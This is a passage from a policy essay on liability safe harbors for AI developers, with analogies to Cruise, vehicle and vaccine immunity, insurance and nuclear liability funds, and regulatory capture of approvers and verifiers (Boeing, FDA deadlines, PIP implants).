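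Concealment was probably a large part of why the suspension did so much damage, though the DMV might have suspended a company for the dragging alone. Another driver had caused the first collision, and Cruise could address the car's mistake with a software update. But a regulator can't decide how to treat a fault if it doubts the company's account, because most of the evidence about driverless cars comes from the companies that run them.

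The Cruise case also shows that a company can conceal a fact while handing over the evidence of it. NHTSA had the full video within a day. In the example release, a developer could give the regulator all 900 million filter records without mentioning the 11-day outage. A safe harbor should require the developer to state each material deviation in writing and to correct any report that turns out to be incomplete, and delivering the raw data should not satisfy either duty.

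The year-long forfeiture is too harsh for a late report but much easier to justify for concealment. Hiding a deviation lowers the chance of detection, and so reduces the expected fine just when the developer has behaved worst. Protection should end when the misleading report is filed and return only after the developer has corrected it and the regulator has checked the correction. The rule should allow for honest mistakes, since a company writing a report within a day of an accident will get details wrong. But Cruise's report left out an event that the company's own video showed.

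The criminal settlement itself gave Cruise conditional protection. Under a three-year agreement, prosecutors put off the charge as long as Cruise cooperated with investigators, ran a safety compliance program and reported on it every year. If Cruise failed to meet its obligations, prosecutors could pursue the original offense. The penalty was all-or-nothing, but it applied to a company that had already admitted filing a false report.

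### Vehicle standards do not block lawsuits

Under 49 U.S.C. 30103(e), compliance with a federal vehicle safety standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the judge-made law behind most injury suits. An injured driver can therefore argue that a car should have been safer than the standard required.

The sentence preserving lawsuits does not protect all of them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a 1987 Honda that had no driver's airbag. The Transportation Department had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems, and the Court held 5–4 that a verdict requiring airbags would conflict with that choice. In 2011 the Court allowed a suit over a missing shoulder belt in a Mazda minivan, because giving manufacturers a choice of belts was not an important goal of the regulation. An AI regulator that approved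 one safeguard over another for stated reasons might therefore unintentionally block some lawsuits, even if the statute tried to preserve them.

Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA doesn't approve them before sale. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) explains that a company can generally add a self-driving system to a compliant vehicle without the agency's permission, and that no federal standard measures how well the system drives.

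That document proposed a voluntary program called AV STEP, which was closer to an approved deployment plan. A company would have submitted its safety case and an independent assessment of it, and NHTSA would have set terms for taking part. The company would then have reported regularly and after certain events, and NHTSA would have published much of the information. In return, participants could have gained public trust and, if they needed it, an exemption from standards written for cars with human drivers. The program would have offered no protection from lawsuits, and NHTSA wrote that acceptance "would not be an assurance of safety".

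NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. The agency expected few companies to join, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, had warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. The National Safety Council wanted the program to be mandatory. Commenters also doubted the independent assessors, whom NHTSA had considered essential.

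AV STEP's failure supports TechNet's argument that developers won't volunteer for oversight without a clear incentive. It is weaker evidence that the incentive has to be protection from lawsuits. Companies could already put compliant cars on the road without joining, and those that needed exemptions had other ways to get them. NHTSA expanded one exemption program in 2025, and Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that the agency was writing guidance to speed up another. A voluntary AI program would have the same weakness if developers could release the same models without joining.

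### The 2026 vehicle bills

Two approaches to liability are competing in Congress. One, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require manufacturers to write a safety case for each version of a self-driving system and give it to NHTSA on request. NHTSA would not have to approve it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), a state could not ban a system that had a safety case, but injured people would keep their common-law claims.

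Members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced that bill 12–11 in February. Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted no (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). A separate framework for self-driving trucks is part of a $580 billion transportation bill that a House committee approved 62–2 in May (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The framework would require manufacturers to show that a self-driving truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. In mid-November the transportation bill was still pending, and petitions were urging Democrats to abandon it (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

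Other proposals would reverse section 30103(e). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026) would replace "does not exempt" with "exempts" for claims that a manufacturer should have exceeded a federal standard. In August, Senators Deb Fischer and Cynthia Lummis, the sponsor of the RISE Act, introduced a bill with the same aim, the *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026). Obernolte, the lead sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, co-sponsors the House version. Victims could still sue over manufacturing defects, breach of warranty or a failure to meet the standards, according to Fischer's office in *Fischer Introduces Legislation Addressing Excessive Trucking Lawsuits*.

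In that release, Alex Rosen of the American Trucking Associations argues that NHTSA's expert judgment should carry more weight than hindsight in court. Justice Scalia made a similar argument in *Riegel*, but in that case FDA had examined the particular catheter. NHTSA sets minimum standards for whole classes of vehicles and does not review individual models before sale. The Fischer bill would therefore give vehicle makers something close to the protection that makers of PMA devices have, even though their vehicles would get less individual review than a 510(k) device does.

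The Fischer bill would probably not protect self-driving software yet, because no federal standard covers how the software drives. If Congress also passed the SELF DRIVE Act, NHTSA would have to write a safety case standard, and a manufacturer that met it could cite the Fischer bill when a crash victim sued. The victim would cite the SELF DRIVE Act's clause preserving lawsuits. Courts would probably follow that clause because it is more specific, but Congress could avoid the dispute by making the two bills consistent.

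### Britain's choice of whom to protect

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also grants an immunity, but to the person in the driver's seat, who can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while it is driving itself, such as for running a red light. Section 51 requires a criminal defendant who relies on this immunity to prove that its conditions applied. The Act makes a licensed or authorized company responsible for how a self-driving vehicle drives. That company, usually the manufacturer or developer, must also make sure the vehicle keeps passing the government's self-driving test, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*.

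The Act moves responsibility from someone with little control over the driving to the company that designed the driving system. An AI safe harbor would do the opposite, moving part of the loss from the developer that controls the model to a hospital that never used it.

In Britain, a 2018 law makes the vehicle's insurer compensate victims when a self-driving car causes an accident, and victims don't have to prove that the company was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. If a company breaks a regulatory requirement, the government can also order it to compensate road users, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance", as CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains. The regulator can change, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorization, with a faster procedure for urgent cases.

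Much of the system still depends on detailed regulations, which the government aims to finish in 2027, according to Carrilho, so there is no record yet of how it handles deviations. Its insurance arrangement could still be a model for protecting AI developers at less cost to victims. The developer's insurer could pay the hospital first, and the approved plan would matter only in a later dispute between the insurer and the developer. This would work well for an attack that caused $200 million in losses at one hospital, but losses of $10 billion would probably exceed any policy the developer could buy, and the statute would still have to specify who bears the rest.

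## Whether protected developers take less care

A developer can follow its plan exactly and still be careless about everything the plan leaves out. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost of harm, and a safe harbor moves that cost from the developer to the people its model injures. How much care declines depends on how well the threat of lawsuits encouraged it before.

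### How lawsuits affect spending on safety

The standard model comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, which a journal published the next year, considers a company that spends *x* on precautions. That leaves a chance *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. Society would want the company to minimize the total of the two costs:

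x + p(x) × h

The company expects to pay only part of the harm. If victims make it pay with probability *q*, and it owns assets worth *y*, it minimizes

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and everything the company owns. A company therefore spends too little if victims might fail to collect or if it couldn't pay them in full. Under immunity *q* is zero, and the company spends only what the regulator requires.

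Suppose the misuse filter in the example release costs $20 million a year to run and lowers the yearly chance of the $10 billion harm from 0.5% to 0.2%. The filter then cuts expected harm by $30 million a year, which is $10 million more than it costs.

| Chance that victims win | Damages the filter saves the developer each year | Does the developer run it? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $24 million | Yes |
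| 50% | $15 million | No |
| Zero (immunity) | Nothing | Only if the plan requires it |

The break-even point is two-thirds, because two-thirds of $30 million is the $20 million cost. Nobody knows whether the odds in real lawsuits over AI would be above or below that. They could easily be lower, because the hospital would have a hard time proving causation.

Limited assets weaken the incentive further. A developer worth $2 billion would skip the filter even if victims always won, because it can't lose more than $2 billion. Cutting the chance of that loss by 0.3 percentage points is worth only $6 million a year to it.

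### What the regulator does not know

If lawsuits are unreliable, a regulator could require the filter, but the company usually knows more about its own risks than the regulator does. In Shavell's model the regulator can't tell companies apart, so it sets one standard to suit the average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on precautions and riskier ones spend too little. A regulator that approved individual deployment plans would do better because it would see each model's test results, but it still couldn't require a safeguard it didn't know about.

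Suppose the developer's engineers know about the $3 million safeguard, but the filing doesn't mention it. Suppose also that the safeguard works only alongside the filter, and that victims would win half the time.

| Rules | Safeguards in use | Yearly cost of safeguards | Yearly expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits, no plan | Neither | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Plan with immunity | Filter | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
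| Plan and lawsuits | Both | $23 million | $10 million | $33 million |

With lawsuits alone, the developer risks $25 million a year in damages because reducing them to $5 million would cost $23 million. Once the plan requires the filter, the developer voluntarily adds the extra safeguard, which costs $3 million and saves it $5 million.

Shavell found the same pattern more generally. Unless lawsuits are very weak or work perfectly, combining them with regulation works better than using either alone. Regulators can also set a lower standard when companies can still be sued, because the threat of lawsuits pushes riskier companies to exceed it. A plan should therefore be stricter if it comes with immunity than if it doesn't.

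The economic model leaves out reputation. A developer whose AI model was used to shut down a hospital network would lose customers, so it would have some reason to add the safeguard even with immunity. That reason is weakest when nobody can tell which company's model the criminal used.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, considered companies that don't know how much care a court will demand. That uncertainty makes negligence law inefficient on its own, and a safety standard set in advance can correct the problem. They too concluded that the standard should be lower than it would be without lawsuits. So developers who complain about unpredictable juries have a good argument for an approved plan, but a weaker one for immunity.

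Sometimes the regulator knows more about a risk than the company does. In an extension of his model, Shavell showed that a company that underestimates its risk can take too little care even if it expects to pay for all the harm. The NSA, for example, may know things about foreign hackers that no developer does, and the threat of a lawsuit can't make a developer act on a danger it doesn't know about.

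### An economic argument for immunity

The argument for immunity is stronger when fear of lawsuits keeps good products off the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, note that courts make mistakes, so a company with a safe product can still lose a lawsuit. Some companies will stay out of the market because of that risk, which is a loss to society if their products would have benefited people beyond those who paid for them. A regulator can reduce the loss by judging products in advance and limiting liability for those it finds safe.

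The regulator makes mistakes too, and will call some unsafe products safe. Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that immunity is still the best rule if even those products would do more good than harm without extra precautions, and that otherwise courts should reduce damages but not eliminate them. They think immunity might suit some drugs with very large benefits, but not cars or airplanes.

The example release might pass their test. Without the filter, its expected harm is $50 million a year, and a widely used model could easily be worth more than that to the public. But the result depends on the 0.5% estimate. If the true chance were 5%, the expected harm would be $500 million a year.

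The argument also depends on developers holding back models if they have no protection. If victims won 80% of the time, an unprotected developer that ran the filter would expect to pay $16 million a year in damages. That is about 0.3% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in sales, the level at which the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties begin, and would be unlikely to keep a popular model off the market. A smaller developer, or one that feared a single ruinous judgment more than the average cost, might still hesitate.

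### What happened after earlier limits on liability

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) found that accidents became rarer after Congress limited lawsuits against manufacturers of small planes. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most product liability claims against these manufacturers once a plane was 18 years old. The paper studied a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. Manufacturers had made their design decisions long before a plane turned 18, so reaching that age changed the owner's ability to sue but not the plane's safety features.

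The yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11% for the older planes, from a base of 0.74%. Helland and Tabarrok got almost the same figure for only the planes that turned 18 after the law passed. They found no such drop when they reran the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, so age alone probably doesn't explain the result. The published version of the study put the decline at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

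Pilots and owners who could no longer sue seem to have taken more care. They flew much less at night, for example, and retired old planes sooner. The hospital in the example release has far fewer ways to protect itself. It can improve its own security, but can't decide who uses the model or whether the filter runs. Helland and Tabarrok note that this kind of moral hazard matters little for products whose users can't do much to prevent accidents.

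Their method also held the manufacturers' care constant, though a safe harbor might reduce it. In their theoretical model, a manufacturer that bears a smaller share of the damages spends less on safety. The aviation result is more relevant to the 200 organizations in Stage A, which control their own accounts. If they couldn't sue the developer over their own losses, they might guard their passwords better.

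#### Vaccines

Congress came closer to the proposed bargain when it protected vaccine manufacturers while FDA continued to regulate them. Since October 1988, people injured by a covered vaccine have had to file a claim with the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program before they can sue the manufacturer. A tax on each dose pays for the awards. Claimants don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, and the program presumes that the vaccine caused any listed injury that appears within a set time. People who reject the program's decision can still sue, but the law bars some kinds of claim.

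Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, compared two similar vaccines. One protected against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), and its pertussis component had drawn many lawsuits. The other had no pertussis component. After the program began, the pre-tax price of the first vaccine fell by 34%, while the price of the second rose slightly.

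Philipson and colleagues then looked for an effect on safety by counting reports of health problems after vaccination. They found 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses for five childhood vaccines introduced before the program and 9.28 for eight introduced afterward. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gave no sign that manufacturers had become careless.

The safety comparison is much weaker than the price comparison. The reporting system started in 1990, so it has no data from before the program. Anyone can file a report, and nobody has to establish that the vaccine caused the problem. The two groups of vaccines also prevent different diseases.

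The researchers explain this by arguing that FDA already demands more safety than lawsuits would produce. They point out that drug companies seldom run more trials than FDA requires. If they are right, removing the lawsuits makes vaccines cheaper without making them less safe. The same reasoning would apply to AI only if its regulator were about as demanding. In the example, the developer would have done more than the plan required if it had no immunity, so immunity leaves the public without the $3 million safeguard.

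The program also compensates people injured by vaccines. Successful claimants received an average of about $1 million each through 2009, compared with about $420,000 for vaccine injury claims in the early 1980s, both in 2008 dollars. NDSU's *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP) and Vaccine Manufacturer Liability* (2025) reports that the program has paid about $4.8 billion so far. Neither Ohio's bill nor Illinois's SB 3444 appears to include a similar fund.

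#### Implants and toxic waste

Research on medical implants examines a different concern, that liability discourages new products. Galasso and Luo estimate that implant patents fell 36% relative to patents for other medical devices after the lawsuits against DuPont. Patenting recovered four to five years after the 1998 safe harbor for suppliers. They estimate that the lost devices cost the public at least $4.1 billion a year.

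Other research suggests that liability can encourage innovation, partly because companies facing lawsuits have a reason to invent safer products. Galasso and Luo cite a study from the 1990s which found that large companies with higher liability costs did more research. Their own earlier work found that medical device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' malpractice liability. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, their study of lawsuits against device companies, found fewer new products in the affected categories but no slowdown in patenting.

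These studies measure invention rather than care. The best evidence about care, and about harm to outsiders, comes from research on toxic waste. Under the federal Superfund law, the Environmental Protection Agency can make companies pay to clean up sites they polluted. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company pays for a bankrupt subsidiary's site. Some federal appeals courts already applied a narrow rule, so the decision changed little in their regions. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in those regions with plants in regions where parent companies gained new protection.

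Over the next five years, the newly protected plants released 5–9% more toxic waste on land than the others. They also cut pollution-reducing changes to their production processes by 15–17%. Their output didn't change measurably, so the extra waste came from taking less care rather than making more goods. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries less able to pay their debts.

Like the hospital, most people who live near a toxic dump did not agree to the risk and can do little about it. But routine dumping is easier to measure than a rare catastrophe, and the parent companies were protected without having to follow an approved plan. A strict plan could prevent some of the same loss of care among AI developers. The dumping case is still the closest of these to AI, and it suggests that protected companies take somewhat less care, especially when they are short of money.

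### What protection might buy

Supporters can reply that liability does little to prevent the worst harms. Shavell's model supports this for cases where victims rarely win or companies can pay only a small part of the harm. In those cases, no company does more than the regulator requires, even if it can be sued. The $2 billion developer is in that position. Even if its plan required the filter and victims always won, the extra $3 million safeguard would save it only $2 million a year.

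The reply fails for smaller harms. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would halve a 2% yearly chance of an attack that did $200 million of damage to one hospital. It would reduce expected harm by $2 million a year. If victims won 80% of the time, it would save the same developer $1.6 million a year in expected damages, so the developer would buy it unless it had immunity. Protection therefore reduces care most where the developer could have paid all the damages. This is one argument for protecting small developers only in catastrophes, although that would leave the victims of the largest disasters with nothing.

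Weak lawsuits can also make the bargain worthwhile for the public. Suppose a voluntary plan requires only the filter and gives the developer immunity in return.

| Chance that victims win | Without the bargain | With the bargain on offer | Victims' yearly unpaid losses, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No filter | Developer declines | $35 million, $35 million |
| 50% | No filter | Developer joins and runs the filter | $25 million, $20 million |
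| 80% | Filter | Developer joins and runs the filter | $4 million, $20 million |

If victims have a 50% chance of winning in court, the developer would rather pay $20 million for the filter and be protected than face $25 million in expected damages. Victims as a group are better off even though they can no longer collect anything, because attacks are so much rarer. At 80%, they are much worse off, because the developer would have run the filter even without protection. At 30%, the developer expects to pay so little in damages that it wouldn't buy the filter to gain protection. On these figures, offering protection improves safety only if the victims' chance of winning is between 40% and two-thirds. Requiring the filter by law while still allowing lawsuits would ensure its use at any of these odds, if legislators were willing to do it.

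Liability protection might also encourage developers to record and share safety information. An engineer's memo about a safeguard that managers rejected would be a plaintiff's best evidence in a lawsuit, so a developer's lawyers have reason to discourage such memos. Ball adds that developers who share safety research with one another risk breaking antitrust law, and that a government agency or private oversight body could act as a go-between.

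But immunity also gives a developer less reason to look for safeguards. The rule for brand-name drug warnings protects a company only if the regulator rejected the safer option. Under a similar rule, a developer would be at less legal risk after writing a memo about a safer option, as long as it sent the regulator a copy.

### Alternatives to full immunity

The $3 million safeguard is a convenient example for testing milder kinds of protection. Assume the developer already runs the filter and could pay any judgment, and victims win 80% of their court cases.

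| Rule | What the safeguard saves the developer each year | Does the developer add it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lawsuits | $8 million | Yes |
| Damages cut by half | $4 million | Yes |
| Damages capped at $1 billion for all victims | $0.8 million | No |
| Immunity | Nothing | No |
| Immunity, except for known hazards it did not disclose | $8 million | Yes, unless it discloses the hazard instead |
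| Compensation fund that five developers pay into equally | $2 million | No |
| Yearly tax equal to the model's expected harm | $10 million | Yes |

If damages are cut by half, developers still have an incentive to add safeguards that cost little relative to the harm they prevent, but the plan would have to require more expensive ones like the filter. A cap preserves the incentive to prevent smaller harms but removes the incentive to prevent the part of a catastrophe above the cap. If legislators want to relieve developers of some liability for catastrophes, a percentage reduction is the better choice for safety. It is less useful to a developer that mainly fears bankruptcy, since paying half of $10 billion in damages would still ruin most developers.

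#### Exclusions for recklessness and known hazards

Most of the AI bills that offer protection withdraw it for recklessness, which roughly means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. This exception would apply to a manager who saw the filter failing and left it that way. It might not apply to the missing $3 million safeguard, because a jury could find the omission careless but not reckless. An exclusion for known hazards would go further, removing protection from a developer that knew of a specific danger and neither fixed nor reported it, however small the danger had seemed.

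A known-hazard exclusion can discourage testing, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee staff warned. Suppose a $1 million test would reveal a flaw that adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, and fixing the flaw would cost $3 million. An unprotected developer that suspected the flaw would run the test, because spending $4 million would save it $8 million in expected damages. A protected developer would pay nothing if it didn't run the test.

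The exclusion should therefore also cover hazards that outsiders had reported to the developer and hazards it would have found by running the tests its plan required.

#### Required insurance

Insurance can restore some of the incentive to take care that bankruptcy removes. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it might cause, and small oil and gas drillers are a common example. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a 2001 Texas law required drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond what they could pay themselves. Small drillers then broke water protection rules noticeably less often, while the rate among large drillers didn't change. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that most of the small drillers' lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some of the worst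 small drillers left the business.

Insurance gives a developer more reason to add a safeguard when the policy is larger. Suppose the law required the AI developer to carry $1 billion of insurance, and an insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out if victims always collected. The premium would be $2 million a year, or $1 million with the extra safeguard, so the discount wouldn't cover the safeguard's $3 million cost. With a $10 billion policy, the safeguard would cut the premium by $10 million, which is more than it costs. An insurer could also refuse to cover a developer that lacked the safeguard.

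Insurers in Texas could look at a driller's history of spills and violations. Insurers have no comparable record for a new hacking model, so they would have to rely on the same tests as the regulator. They might also refuse to sell a $10 billion policy at any price.

#### Nuclear power's shared fund

The Price-Anderson Act deals with losses too large for one insurer. Each nuclear plant owner buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. After the most serious accidents, the Act also makes operators give up several legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

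The shared fund pays victims better than a bankrupt company could, but Kierans and colleagues point out that capping liability does not limit the harm. A meltdown could cost far more than the fund holds.

If the five or so frontier developers shared a $10 billion loss equally, the developer at fault would pay only $2 billion. The extra safeguard would then save it $2 million a year and cost $3 million. If that developer instead paid the first $2 billion alone and then a fifth of the rest, its share would rise to $3.6 billion and the safeguard would be worth buying. A developer worth less than $3.6 billion would need insurance to cover its share.

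A shared fund also gives each company a reason to watch the others. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. AI developers that had to pay for a rival's carelessness might want similar inspections, though they would be reluctant to let rivals see their models.

Philipson and colleagues report that until 1998 the vaccine program charged companies for risk through a tax on each vaccine, based on how much it expected to pay in claims. The tax was $4.56 a dose for the vaccine with the pertussis component and six cents for the one without it. Congress then replaced those rates with a flat 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents, so making a vaccine safer no longer lowers its tax.

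A similar tax on the example release, set to match its risk, would be $20 million a year, or $10 million with the extra safeguard. The developer would add the safeguard regardless of the victims' chances in court. But to set these amounts, the government would have to know that the safeguard works and that the yearly risk without it is 0.2% rather than 2%. At 2% the tax would be $200 million, so the developer would have a strong reason to argue for the lower figure.

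## Regulatory capture of approvers and verifiers

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator's decisions are steered toward the interests of the firms it oversees. Whenever a tax or an approval depends on a risk estimate, the developer gains from a low estimate and will try to persuade whoever sets it. A safe harbor makes capture more profitable because approval then saves the developer its expected liability costs as well as permitting release.

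### What a lenient approver is worth

Suppose victims of the example release win 80% of their cases and the developer can pay any judgment. The table shows the developer's annual costs for safeguards and expected damages, depending on what the approved plan requires.

| Plan requires | Developer can be sued | Developer has immunity |
|---|---|---|
| The filter and the $3 million safeguard | $31 million | $23 million |
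| The filter only | $31 million | $20 million |
| Neither | $31 million | $0 |

A developer that can be sued buys both safeguards whatever the plan requires, so it gains nothing from a lenient regulator. A developer with immunity gains $23 million a year if the regulator requires neither safeguard instead of both. Even if victims won only half their cases, a developer without immunity would save just $3 million a year under a lenient regulator.

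The public has more at stake in total but much less per person. Dropping both safeguards would raise expected harm from $10 million a year to $50 million. If the extra $40 million fell evenly on 6,000 hospitals, each would lose about $6,700 a year, too little to justify sending a lawyer to the regulator's hearings.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, built a general theory on this imbalance in his 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He argued that industries often seek out regulation because a government can keep out competitors and do other things they can't do themselves. Small groups with a lot at stake organize better than a large public whose members each have little at stake. As evidence, he showed that in the 1930s, American states where farmers owned more trucks tended to allow heavier ones.

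### A stricter test

Capture is easy to allege because almost any rule helps somebody in the industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), argue that anyone alleging it should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good and the agency should be repaired rather than abolished.

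A regulator that approved the example release without the $3 million safeguard might have been captured, but it might also have been short of staff or have heard a good argument that the safeguard didn't work. Outsiders would struggle to say what the public interest required. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement about the key risks of AI, and that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. Capture of an AI regulator could therefore be very hard to detect, which is a reason to design against it from the start.

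### How influence reaches an approver

Developers hold most of the information approvers need, which gives them influence over approvers even if nobody intends it. Officials who learn about a model from the engineers who built it will tend to worry about the same risks the engineers do.

The prospect of a job in industry can also lead to capture. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that U.S. patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Research on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, has mostly found that those who left for private firms that defend companies had tended to be tougher enforcers. A lawyer can impress a future employer by winning hard cases, but someone who approves deployment plans is more like a patent examiner, who can favor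 a firm by approving its applications.

Fees can make an agency's budget depend on the industry's goodwill. Companies can also shape the standards that approvers apply. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act came from companies and consultancies. Those members may well be the best qualified, and a headcount can't show that they weakened any standard.

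An industry's leaders may favor strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. A safe harbor adds to their advantage. If approval costs several million dollars and brings immunity, a start-up that can't afford it remains liable for harm while its approved competitors are immune. The FDA reduces or waives some fees for small businesses, and an AI regulator could do the same.

### Boeing's employees and the FAA

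The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work, partly because they know the aircraft best. Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight software called MCAS responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure. Career FAA officials also told the committee that their managers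 had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request.

That last finding comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test because it shows that the company acted and a decision shifted in its favor. But some of what went wrong was deception. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. Delegation had left the agency with fewer people who understood the software well enough to notice.

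Congress kept the system but changed it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the employees individually, and a manufacturer's managers may not interfere with their work.

### FDA's deadlines

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA for reviewing their products, and in return the agency has promised to decide most applications by set dates. The fees now pay for about two-thirds of the agency's human drug program. The FDA keeps the money whether or not it approves a drug, so the fees don't directly reward approval. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after the agency has negotiated its targets with the industry.

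In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that FDA approvals bunched just before review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and about 4.4 times the odds of later receiving FDA's most serious warning. The withdrawal figure has a very wide margin of error because few drugs are withdrawn. FDA officials also disputed the data. A 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues again linked approvals near the deadline to more safety problems.

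More evidence is needed to call this capture, because patients also wanted faster decisions and Congress set the deadlines openly. The results still matter for AI, because the example release gets a 30-day review, while a standard drug review takes around ten months. A regulator rushing to meet that deadline would probably cut the parts of the review that outsiders wouldn't notice were missing.

### A certifier that gave notice

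Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. At least 300,000 women received PIP implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. In Europe, manufacturers of such devices choose and pay a private certifier, and PIP's was the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP could hide the silicone.

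TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to check PIP's quality system, not to test implants. In 2017 the EU's highest court largely agreed about the certifier's role, holding that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices but had to act on evidence that something was wrong. French courts disagreed for years about whether patients could recover damages from the firm, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found the firm negligent.

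Nobody has shown that PIP influenced TÜV Rheinland's judgment, so the case better illustrates how little a certifier may do when its client pays it and the rules don't require more. The EU has since required certifiers to make surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. Disguised test attacks would serve the same purpose for an AI verifier.

### Industry influence on AI policy

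Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which problems officials work on, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, 10 mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation and about rules that emphasize some goals at the expense of others. The study does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test because interviews with experts cannot establish that a particular policy changed.

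Most AI bills depend on outside assessors. Many of these assessors are small and could become financially dependent on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* adds that assessors often can't get access to the systems and documents they need, and that demand for their work is limited. An assessor with few possible customers, each of which controls its access, is poorly placed to report unfavorable findings.

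### Verifiers the developer chooses

Under the July FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would hire a licensed verifier of its choice. Fathom welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive market. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that competition would attract talented people from AI companies, insurers and government institutes. King also expects verifiers to protect their reputations, because no developer wants one known for being slow, incompetent or expensive.

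That is probably true, but none of those preferences is for strictness. A developer that wants a clean report would also avoid a verifier known for finding problems. With perhaps five customers in the market, a verifier with two clients could lose half its income by offending one.

The bill uses licensing to guard against the capture of verifiers. Under the House text, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding and submit its methods for approval. It would lose its license if a model it had verified fell short of the required safety level, unless it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This gives the verifier a good reason to report the problems it finds. The Under Secretary could use extra assessments to check its findings, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers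 were independent.

The threat to revoke a verifier's license is weaker if few others could take over its clients. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that the market for verifiers will take years to set up. If only two verifiers existed, revoking one license would leave the other with every client, so a regulator might tolerate mediocre work.

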